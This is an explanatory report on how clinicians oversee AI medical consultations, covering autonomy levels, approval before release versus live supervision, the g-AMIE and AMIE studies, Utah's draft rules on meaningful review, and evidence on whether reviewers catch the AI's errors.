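# Human oversight of AI medical consultations: when a clinician should be involved

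## How an AI consultation works and where a clinician can take part

An AI consultation is an online exchange in which a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to hold a conversation, takes a patient's history and gives or prepares medical advice. Some people use general chatbots that aren't run by a clinic. Others use a hybrid service, in which an AI and clinicians share the work of a consultation under stated rules. These rules vary considerably. In one service a doctor signs every piece of advice before it goes out, while in another a doctor reads a sample of the conversations some days later, well after the patients have acted on the advice.

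The safeguard is commonly called "human in the loop", a term that covers nearly all of these arrangements. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes the concept as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". The term leaves out important details, above all when the clinician sees the case and whether there is still time to change what happens to the patient.

AI consultations are already common. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. In January the company had reported that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so, or roughly 200 million people, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. Both counts include people who want help with a lab result or a healthier routine,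 so fewer people must be describing a symptom and getting advice about it.

Surveys come closer to that number, at least for the United States. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026 for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% of adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, with 25% using them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In KFF's March poll, about one user in five named the cost of seeing a provider, or the lack of a regular one, as a major reason for using AI. Some of those people may see no clinician about the problem. More often, people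 use both AI and a doctor. West Health (2026), working with Gallup, found that over half of recent users research questions with AI before or after seeing a doctor.

### The stages, with a sore throat as the example

Suppose a 41-year-old woman writes at nine in the evening that she has had a sore throat and a fever for two days. A service that can treat her starts by checking her identity. It asks for her name and date of birth to find her record, and for her location because a doctor's licence covers a particular territory. A general chatbot skips most of this and has only the information she types or has chosen to connect.

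The AI then takes a history, asking how the illness began, how high the fever is, whether she has a cough, whether she can swallow, what other illnesses she has and which medicines she takes. Graham, Auger and colleagues point out in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence* that a primary care visit lasts 10 to 15 minutes, while a language model could carry on a conversation for hours, with breaks whenever the patient wants them. But the software cannot examine her by touch. The Centor score, a common aid for judging whether a sore throat is bacterial, counts four signs: fever, no cough, pus on the tonsils and tender glands in the neck. The patient can report the first two and a photograph may show the third, but somebody has to feel her neck for the fourth.

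The AI has to judge urgency while it is still taking the history. It looks for red flags, which are symptoms or facts that suggest serious disease and call for prompt human care. With a sore throat, these include trouble breathing, drooling, a muffled voice and a mouth that will not open fully, since they can mean an abscess or a swelling that threatens the airway. A medicine the patient takes can also be a red flag. Suppose this patient takes carbimazole for an overactive thyroid. In rare cases, the drug stops the body from making enough white blood cells, and a sore throat with fever is often the sign. She needs a blood count that day, even though her symptoms resemble an ordinary cold.

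An AI undertriages a patient when it advises less urgent care than the case needs, such as telling someone who needs urgent treatment to rest at home. It overtriages when it advises more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending a healthy adult with a mild viral infection to an emergency department at midnight. Undertriage can injure the patient directly, while overtriage wastes money, disrupts the patient's sleep, and fills waiting rooms that sicker people need.

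The AI then uses the history to list likely diagnoses. Viruses cause most sore throats in adults, streptococcal bacteria cause a minority, and glandular fever is another possibility. Next, the AI advises the patient to drink fluids and take something for the pain, and explains which changes should prompt her to seek help again. So far the AI has only provided information and advice. A prescription for penicillin, an order for a throat swab or a referral for a blood test takes effect outside the conversation, and somebody with the authority to issue it must do so. The last step is follow-up, perhaps a message two days later asking whether the fever has gone. If it hasn't, the earlier diagnosis may have been wrong, and the AI has to return to the history.

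### Four settings

The same complaint leads to quite different consultations depending on who runs the software. On a general chatbot that isn't connected to a clinic, the consultation ends with advice. The AI can urge the patient to see a doctor, but no doctor receives the case. Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so the information the model receives might now include the carbimazole. OpenAI warns that medication lists may still show a drug the patient has stopped taking, and that ChatGPT does not replace the judgment of medical professionals.

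Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, distinguish these connected systems from generic chatbots, which mainly answer one question at a time, and from clinical AI that works inside a hospital's record system and under its governance. They add that one session can run from low-risk functions, such as preparing questions for a visit, to higher-risk ones, such as medication advice. The sore-throat patient, using a chatbot with no instructions on where to stop, might first ask what soothes a throat and, three messages later, whether to take the amoxicillin left over from last year.

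A telehealth service with its own doctors can complete every stage of a consultation. It has the patient's identity and record, licensed clinicians and a way to send prescriptions to the pharmacy, so it can involve a clinician at any point.

In the third setting, the AI takes a history before a booked visit. Graham and colleagues describe an AI assistant that talks to a patient on a waiting list and summarises the conversation for the clinician, who can then arrange tests before the appointment. This setting is mostly safe because the patient will see a human whatever the AI concludes. The exception is when a patient reports symptoms that can't wait for the appointment. If the woman with the sore throat is booked for Friday and tells the assistant on Monday that she cannot swallow her own saliva, someone has to read the summary that day.

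Finally, clinicians use some AI tools that the patient may never see. For example, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents in November 2026 that operate a health organisation's software, as well as improved answers to clinical questions. In this setting, a doctor examines the throat and the AI proposes a diagnosis or drafts the paperwork. This is hardly an AI consultation, since the AI does not interview the patient, but the doctor must still check what the AI has written, as in the other settings. Regulators have gone further in approving tools for this setting than for the others. Graham and colleagues counted one language-model product approved for diagnostic decision support, the European Dr Valmed, and none approved to take histories interactively and diagnose.

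### What the clinician does, and what the patient notices

Under approval before release, a clinician checks and signs each piece of advice before the patient receives it. This is called asynchronous oversight when the check happens after the chat has ended, as it does with g-AMIE, a research system from Google. The woman with the sore throat answers the AI's questions, reads that a doctor will look at her case, and waits twenty minutes or until morning for a message the doctor has approved. If the AI forgot to ask about medicines, a doctor with her record open may spot the carbimazole and telephone her. A doctor who sees only the AI's summary is unlikely to catch the omission, because nothing in the summary shows that the question was missed.

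The reviewer is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with clinicians. A tidy draft headed "viral sore throat" makes it easy for the doctor to confirm the diagnosis and move on.

In live supervision, a clinician follows the conversation as it happens. The patient gets answers immediately and may not know that anyone is watching. If the AI doesn't ask about her medicines, the doctor can type the question while she is still at the keyboard, which is an advantage over reviewing a finished draft. But the conversation continues unless the doctor steps in, and a doctor following six conversations can miss the point where one of them needs intervention.

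In other services the AI works alone until something triggers a handover, in which a clinician takes charge of the case. The handover trigger may be a rule, a score or an event, such as a red flag, a low confidence estimate or a patient's request for a person. If the woman reports that she is drooling, a nurse calls her within minutes, but if she reports nothing alarming, she gets her advice and no human reads the exchange. The missing question about medicines does the most harm here, because a fact that never comes up cannot trigger a handover. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue for a similar planned division, in which the AI acts alone on a defined subset of cases and supports clinicians on the rest.

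Retrospective review means a clinician checks consultations after the advice or prescription has gone out. If a patient collects her penicillin on Tuesday and a doctor finds a mistake on Thursday, the service can at best call her and apologize. The benefit goes mostly to later patients, if the service corrects what the review finds. Often nobody reads the case at all. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks an initial batch of renewals in each drug class beforehand, and the service then samples about 10% for review, which leaves about 90% unread.

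When no clinician is involved, the patient has to check the AI's advice. In KFF's May poll, 56% of US adults said they were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from an AI chatbot, compared with 80% for information from a doctor or other provider. Such confidence would not help the woman on carbimazole, who needs a blood count but has no reason to doubt advice that fits her symptoms.

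Services combine these forms and change them over time. Graham and colleagues expect clinicians to move, as evidence accumulates, from being "in the loop", where they approve the AI's drafts, to being "on the loop", where they oversee automated behaviour within limits, and perhaps, in the longer term, to being "off the loop".

### The autonomy gradient

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a more exact scale. Its five levels, A0 to A4, depend mainly on whether the AI has authority to carry out an action and whether a human must authorise that action in each case. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the sore throat.

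| Level | Name | The AI's part | In the sore-throat case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supplies information | Explains how long a sore throat usually lasts |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a decision, which a human makes and carries out | Ranks the likely causes and suggests a throat swab |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that needs a human's authorisation in each case | Fills in a penicillin prescription, which waits for a doctor's signature |
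| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Carries out an action within set limits, with no approval of the individual case | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy if the patient meets written criteria |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | Follows the patient for a week, ordering tests and changing treatment as her answers change |

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. For example, a single telehealth system may explain what a throat swab is (A0), draft an antibiotic prescription for signature (A2) and book the swab without asking anyone (A3). Labelling the whole service A2 would hide that it books swabs without approval. The level can also change without any change to the model. If the company removes the approval screen, the prescription moves from A2 to A3, even though the AI is no more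 accurate than before. Conversely, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a highly capable system has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve its actions before they take effect.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sets out a stepwise method that hospitals can use to apply this idea. The hospital lists the separate tasks in a workflow, such as summarising, reviewing medication or setting priorities in triage. It gives each task a tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how far it depends on a physician's judgment of context. It then considers whether features such as irreversible harm or conflicting information call for closer review, and decides who may act on the result. In the sore throat example, a summary of the patient's symptoms and a judgment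 that she can safely wait until morning would fall into different tiers, even though the same model wrote both.

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. Between A1 and A2 the AI begins to prepare actions that someone could release with a click, and between A2 and A3 it begins to release them itself. The second boundary matters more, because up to A2 an AI mistake reaches the patient only if the clinician lets it through. In an invented example, the AI is wrong in 2% of 10,000 consultations, and a reviewing doctor corrects half of its errors. Patients then receive 200 wrong decisions at A3 and 100 at A2. If the doctor also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct drafts, that adds 98 errors and brings the A2 total to 198. If the doctor catches no errors, A2 gives patients no protection. The importance of the second boundary therefore depends on how well the clinician reviews the AI's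 work.

Beyond the line, people still make decisions, but about groups of patients. For example, months before a patient falls ill, someone has written the criteria under which an adult with a fever, no cough and no known allergy gets penicillin. If the criteria omit thyroid drugs, the omission affects every patient on carbimazole. Liu and Liu therefore ask for two documents. An automation scope of practice records what the system may do and under which conditions, much as a clinician's scope of practice lists the tasks, patients and drugs the clinician may handle. An autonomy safety case gives the evidence for that authority, drawn from the place where the system runs, and states the remaining risks. The operator should withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the supporting conditions fail. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level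 for some tasks.

The line between drafting an action and taking it also matters more when the action cannot be undone. A service can correct a badly worded follow-up message the next morning, but it cannot take back a penicillin tablet that an allergic patient has swallowed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats drafting an order and placing it as different levels of agency and recommends human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence steps.

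The gradient measures whether a clinician has authorised the individual case, not how much attention they gave it. Approval before release is therefore A2, and prescribing with only retrospective review is A3. Live supervision is also A3 whenever the AI's actions go ahead unless the doctor objects, because nobody has authorised the individual case, even though a doctor who watched the whole conversation may know the patient far better than one who signed a draft.

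The scale fits general chatbots less well. A chatbot that tells the woman to rest at home carries out no order, so its execution authority places it at A0 or A1. Those levels sound reassuring because a clinician is supposed to weigh the suggestion, but no clinician is involved here. Liu and Liu present the gradient as a proposal, and they want independent evaluators to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

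### Two hundred signatures an hour

A telehealth service whose doctor signs 200 AI drafts an hour can describe itself as A2, because a named physician approves every draft before the patient sees it. But the doctor has only 18 seconds for each draft. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough to read some 70 words, with no time to open the record or think. The doctor could read "sore throat and fever, two days, no breathing difficulty, advise fluids and pain relief" and sign without seeing the carbimazole, which is in a list one click away.

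This service does not meet the gradient's definition of A2. Liu and Liu require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. The doctor's signature is explicit and applies to one patient, but it is not informed, because the doctor has had no chance to learn the relevant facts. In practice the AI is making the decision, so the service should supply the evidence required for A3.

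Lawmakers in Utah have reached a similar view. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill, posted on 24 November, that defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft names five practices that do not count:

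- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking after the output has reached the patient
- confirming merely that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- sign-off by a clinician whose workload, haste or lack of information rules out a proper judgment of each output

The last item describes the doctor with 200 drafts. Under the bill, a system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review counts as autonomous even if clinicians sign its output, and it may operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The fourth item would also exclude the usual kind of live supervision.

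The company running the service can fairly reply that some consultation drafts take less time to review than others, and that 18 seconds may be enough to confirm that a patient with a red flag should go to hospital now. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft gives no figure for how many outputs are too many, and any single figure would be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others. But the service would need to show which consultation drafts are quick to review, and the sore throat case looked like one of them until somebody read the medicine list.

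Quick approval of an AI's decisions can also be a risk to the clinician, more than to the patient. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, use the term "liability sink" for a clinician whom a company places at the end of the process to take the blame for an AI's errors, including those caused by earlier choices the clinician couldn't control. Their team ran mock consultations with NHS clinicians and actors under six models of AI support. In one kind of model, the AI dealt with patients outside the consulting room and the clinician later approved or vetoed its decisions. Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened.

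## Clinicians who approve or watch each consultation

Google's research system g-AMIE interviews the patient but must not say what is wrong or what to do about it. A primary care doctor decides that later and must approve any advice before the patient receives it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested the system with actors playing patients. The name is short for "guardrailed AMIE", and the guardrail is the ban on giving advice. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research AI for medical conversations, which the company has also tested on long-term care in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*.

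Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then had a doctor watch on a shared screen while AMIE chatted with real patients. In this arrangement, AMIE did suggest possible diagnoses during the chat.

### How g-AMIE interviews without advising

The system splits the work among three programs, called agents, which all run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model. The dialogue agent talks to the patient in three phases. First, it asks about the patient's complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it gives the patient a summary to correct, takes any last questions, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.

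The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. The dialogue agent has instructions not to give advice, but the researchers thought these were too weak on their own, because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. If the guardrail agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to keep the wait short.

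After the chat, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses, with reasons) and plan (the next steps). The agent first summarises the facts, then works out the assessment and plan from that summary and the transcript, and finally drafts a plain-language message to the patient. An error in an early step can affect later ones. In one test case, the agent left the patient's upper-right abdominal pain out of the note and then ranked gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

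### Where advice begins

Vedadi and colleagues define individualised medical advice as either a patient-specific diagnosis drawn from symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a medicine, test, referral or lifestyle change. By this definition, "viruses cause most sore throats" is general information, while "yours is probably viral" and "you should have a blood count" are advice.

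Many sentences are harder to classify as advice or not. While building the guardrail, the researchers had three medical students rate 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE chats on a five-point scale, from definitely not advice to definitely advice. The students agreed 80% of the time. The researchers then used the ratings of the two students who agreed most with each other as the reference. The guardrail's classifier matched that reference on 96% of turns, but choosing those two students had already removed much of the disagreement.

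In one of the borderline cases from the test consultations, a patient gave a blood pressure reading and g-AMIE replied that "it would be helpful to get a more detailed log of your readings", adding that "for now, that's fine". Asking for a log is a small recommendation about monitoring. The patient might also take "that's fine" as reassurance about the blood pressure itself, which would be an interpretation of a result. The rater did not class the exchange as definite advice.

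In another case, a patient did not know what "molar pregnancy" meant on her laboratory report. A nurse practitioner explained the condition, in which abnormal tissue grows in place of a viable pregnancy, mentioned its link with cancer, and said that someone should be monitoring her hormone level. The explanation is general information about a diagnosis she already had, but the remark about monitoring fits the definition of a recommendation. This case also did not receive the "definite" rating. A doctor in the test who told a pregnant patient with epilepsy "i will order blood work" clearly broke the rule, since nobody had approved the blood work.

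A ban on advice can also delay advice the patient needs immediately. In one scenario, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain mentioned near the end of the chat that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which usually means bleeding in the stomach or gullet. g-AMIE told her it could be a sign of something significant, declined to discuss tests or cancer, and said that instructions would follow by email. The reviewing doctor later added that she should go to hospital if the vomiting returned. A real patient would not have had that instruction in the meantime. Telling her to seek emergency care would count as individual advice under the definition, so a service that adopts this definition needs an exception for red flags.

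### The review screen and the doctor's choice

Ten outpatient doctors helped design the "clinician cockpit", the screen where the reviewer works. It shows the full transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The reviewing doctor can edit the note and the message, then either signs the message or asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation.

Reviewing the transcript is better than reviewing a summary alone because the doctor can see if the AI never asked the woman with the sore throat about her medicines. But the screen did not include her medical record, so the doctor would have to choose the follow-up consultation to find out about the carbimazole.

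In interviews after the test, seven of the reviewing doctors said they found the note format familiar but the editing tiring, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time. They also wanted options beyond the two they were given, such as telephoning the patient, ordering a blood test or calling an ambulance. A telephone call would have been the obvious response for the woman with the coffee-ground vomit.

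### The comparison with nurse practitioners

Doctors already take responsibility for patients whom someone else has interviewed. In the United States, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (called physician associates in Britain) diagnose and treat many conditions under rules that vary by state. Vedadi and colleagues sort these rules into three kinds. Some clinicians practise independently and answer to their own professional board. Others have a written agreement with a doctor that defines their scope of practice and may include checks on charts or prescriptions. Others work under direct supervision, where the doctor delegates particular tasks and follows them more closely.

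The researchers place g-AMIE nearest to the written agreement, with a scope of practice limited to taking the history. But g-AMIE has much less freedom than most nurse practitioners in what it can tell patients. A nurse practitioner can usually tell a patient in the room that she has tonsillitis. Some clinics require a doctor to countersign a nurse practitioner's prescriptions, tests or referrals, but under g-AMIE's rule a doctor must also approve everything the patient hears about the diagnosis or the plan. At the Boston clinic in the later study, nurse practitioners saw patients with no direct oversight, while the resident doctors, who were still in training, had to settle their plans with a senior doctor.

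The comparison with supervision of human clinicians gives only limited support to the AI arrangement. Supervision of nurse practitioners has a long history but no standard protocol that Google could have copied. Nurse practitioners can also examine the patient, unlike the AI. A senior doctor who supervises a trainee is partly teaching, and expects to step back as the trainee improves.

### The simulated examination

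Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a simulated clinical examination (OSCE), in which actors play patients from scripts and examiners score the consultation. An outside laboratory wrote 60 scenarios, half of them about conditions that British guidance expects a physician associate to diagnose or manage alone, and the rest about other conditions. The researchers favoured harder conditions so that the reviewing doctor would have something to correct.

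Each actor played the same scenario three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The comparison group's median experience was 4.5 years for the 20 doctors, eight years for the ten nurse practitioners, and six years for the ten physician assistants. All 40 had to follow g-AMIE's rules, so they took the history without giving advice and then wrote the note and the message. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years in practice, reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who or what had done the interview. Nineteen independent doctors then rated the results.

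| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats judged free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Chats that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Share of the scripted next steps that the plan included | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
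| Final result, including the review, rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An automated grader, also built on Gemini, produced the figures for diagnoses and next steps, and human raters broadly agreed with its ranking. g-AMIE also covered more of the red-flag questions in the scripts, 64.2% compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. The researchers caution that a good clinician would not ask every question on those lists. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than g-AMIE at recommending follow-up. All three groups often failed to say that a patient needed a higher level of care.

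The reviewing doctors believed that about 40% of the sections they saw needed a clinically significant change, and they reliably corrected invented facts. But when independent raters compared the diagnoses before and after editing, the edits had improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The same doctors improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, in 10 to 12 of 60 cases. One reason may be that g-AMIE's drafts left less to improve. Vedadi and colleagues add that the doctors had no training for the task, and that they and the raters may have pictured different clinics and different readers for the note. The examination shows that g-AMIE gave the reviewing doctors better material than the human groups did, but it does not show that the doctors' review made g-AMIE's diagnoses safer.

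Doctors took slightly longer to review a case handled by g-AMIE than one handled by a human, probably because g-AMIE's notes were wordier. The review still took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. That figure comes from a comparison with an earlier AMIE study, because no doctor in this study held an ordinary consultation.

The human scores are a poor guide to how clinicians normally perform. Stutz and Harris, two of the researchers, explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025) that nobody in the comparison groups had training for this workflow, which Google had designed around the strengths of an AI, and that the comparison would probably "significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities". Medical schools teach doctors to form and test a diagnosis as they ask questions, so a ban on discussing it may disrupt their reasoning as well as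 the way they talk to patients. This may be why the doctors broke the rule most often. The breach figures are also uncertain because only one rater judged each chat.

### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study at Beth Israel Deaconess, which ran from April to November 2025. The patients had booked an urgent but non-emergency visit at a large primary care practice and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and then offered possible diagnoses, worded as topics to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

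The study excluded several of the riskier groups: pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Patients also had to have English as their main language and use a computer rather than a telephone. Of 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those went on to their appointment. Two dropped out because the conversation turned to pregnancy or mental health, which a booking form would not have caught because they had given the clinic a different reason for the visit.

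Seven internal medicine doctors took turns as supervisor. The supervisor joined a video call, watched the patient's screen with camera and microphone off, and had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- serious emotional distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment
- a request from the patient to stop

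When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to correct any errors and answer questions. Both this debrief and the supervisor's power to stop the chat were part of the safeguard.

In Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE, no supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors spoke up on three occasions, during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, the supervisor corrected the date of a past operation that AMIE had placed in the future. According to *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Even the higher number is small, but the corrections show that AMIE can make errors in chats that supervisors don't stop. *The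 Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

To measure accuracy, three doctors read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE listed that diagnosis first in 55 of 98 cases (56%), among its first three in 73 (75%) and among its first seven in 88 (90%). A list of seven is much more useful to a doctor who can examine the patient and order tests than to a patient deciding alone whether to stay at home.

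A panel of doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical, with 91 getting the top rating compared with 73 of AMIE's, and more cost-effective, with 86 getting the top rating compared with 66. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, expected this gap, because AMIE could neither read the medical record nor examine the patient. With less information, an AI has reason to keep more diagnoses open and to propose more tests. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so the study did not test what would happen if they followed them.

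### What a single-arm study of 100 patients can show

In a single-arm study every participant gets the same treatment, so there is no comparison group. Such a study can still show that an arrangement works in practice, and this one did. Most patients who started the chat finished it, and they rated the conversation highly. The study also exposed practical problems that a simulation would miss. Many patients needed help with logins and screen sharing. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the visiting clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the transcript. In 33 of the other 44, they said they found the transcript helpful.

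The study cannot show that patients fared better than they would have without AMIE, or that visits were shorter, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say so. Google has since begun a randomised study with the telehealth company Included Health, announced in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that study as still under way.

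The number of patients also limits what the absence of stops can prove. If one chat in 100 truly needed stopping, a study of 100 chats would still have a 37% chance of seeing none (0.99 to the power of 100). If three in 100 did, the chance would be about 5%. The result therefore makes a rate much above 3% unlikely, but it is consistent with 100 or even 300 dangerous chats a month in a service that handles 10,000. The true rate might also be far lower.

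The result also does not carry over easily to unsupervised use. The patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful and less inclined to argue with the AI. No patient went on to emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE can recognise an emergency in a real patient and send them to hospital.

AMIE's accuracy may be overstated, because in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on a clinician's judgment. That clinician may have read AMIE's list before the visit and been influenced by it. AMIE scored somewhat higher in these cases, although they may have been easier. Its accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, which are better evidence.

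### Time, delay and the errors each form can stop

Requiring a doctor's approval before release saves a limited amount of the doctor's time. Suppose a full text consultation takes a doctor 20 minutes. If review takes 40% less time, as with g-AMIE, each case needs 12 minutes and a doctor can approve five an hour. A doctor who signs 200 an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is not the kind of review g-AMIE tested, so its results don't support that practice.

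Live supervision in the Boston study did not save doctors any time during the chat. A doctor watched the whole chat, helped with the technology beforehand and held the debrief afterwards, and then a second clinician saw the patient. Older patients took especially long because many typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. The supervisors said they mostly observed, which suggests that one doctor might follow several chats at once. But each chat in the study had its own supervisor, so the study did not test whether that would be safe.

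When a clinician must approve the AI's advice before release, the patient can chat at once but has to wait for the answer. Live supervision delays the chat itself until a doctor is free to watch, so the Boston patients had to book a time. Someone with a sore throat at nine in the evening might prefer to chat right away and hear back in the morning, but waiting overnight for an answer would be unsafe for the woman with the coffee-ground vomit.

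Review and live supervision also catch different errors. A reviewer has time to reread the transcript and can remove a wrong diagnosis or an unnecessary scan before the patient hears about it. The reviewer is well placed to fix the weakness the Boston panel found in AMIE's plans, because a local doctor knows which tests the clinic can arrange and what they cost. A live supervisor watching for the four stopping criteria would probably let an expensive but harmless plan pass.

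Live supervision has an advantage over approval when the problem lies in the conversation itself. Two of the three remarks in Boston concerned possible emergencies, and the patient heard them on the same call. The supervisor can also notice distress. However, the patient may read a mistake before anyone corrects it. Both live supervision and approval depend on the clinician noticing errors, which reviewers often miss.

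Some services let a chatbot reply to patients directly while clinicians monitor the conversation and step in when needed. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, which patients can choose for many complaints but not for high-risk ones. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. At the end, the doctor reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Therabot, a mental health chatbot, similarly lets clinicians step in within minutes. A bad reply from Mo stands for at most 15 minutes if the doctor meets the deadline and recognises the mistake, but the service can run only as many conversations as its doctors can review in time.

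## Whether a reviewing clinician catches the AI's errors

The argument for having a clinician review AI advice depends on four premises:

- The AI sometimes gives bad advice.
- The clinician can recognise the bad advice from what is on the screen.
- The clinician looks closely enough to do so.
- The clinician does not replace good advice with something worse.

Studies confirm that AI gives bad advice. They provide much less support for the assumptions about the clinician, although most of the experiments were simulations with no real patient waiting for an answer.

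### How often the AI is wrong

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent care clinic that the Cedars-Sinai hospital group runs with the technology company K Health. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat. The AI combines the answers with the medical record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video and decides. Four other doctors, each with at least ten years' experience, later scored both the AI's suggestions and the doctors' decisions.

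| Score | AI's suggestions | Doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's advice was therefore inadequate or potentially harmful in about 14% of visits, and the doctors' decisions were in about 21%. Potentially harmful mistakes included prescribing a drug despite a known allergy. The cases were fairly easy for the AI, because the researchers chose complaints it had handled well before, such as coughs and urinary infections, and left out 133 visits in which it was too unsure to give full advice. The system also combines older kinds of machine learning with rules from medical guidelines, so a language model's error rate could be quite different.

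K Health paid for the study, its employees took part in the scoring, and the scorers could tell the AI's advice from the doctor's. The scorers also often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Of the 199 visits in which the AI and the doctor differed, 114 needed a third scorer because the first two scorers' ratings differed too much.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had a similar problem when they counted errors made by three AI scribes, programs that draft the record of a consultation for a clinician to sign. They reported a failure rate of 24.8%, excluding invented names and dates that a linked patient record would have supplied. But when they gave two families of AI models the same strict instruction for checking notes, one flagged 54.8% of the sample and the other 27.8%. Readers therefore can't learn much from an error rate unless they know who or what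 checked the notes, and how strictly.

### What the clinician can see

At Cedars-Sinai, doctors sometimes did better than the AI because the video visit gave them new information. Some patients told the doctor about a recent COVID-19 infection that they had left out of the chat. In other visits, the doctor could see thrush in the mouth or blood on the white of the eye. A doctor who approves a written draft after the patient leaves can see only the text.

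Some errors in a text are easy to find. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person checking a transcript can compare it with the recording or their memory of what was said. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. The AI's failure to ask the woman with the sore throat about carbimazole is such an omission.

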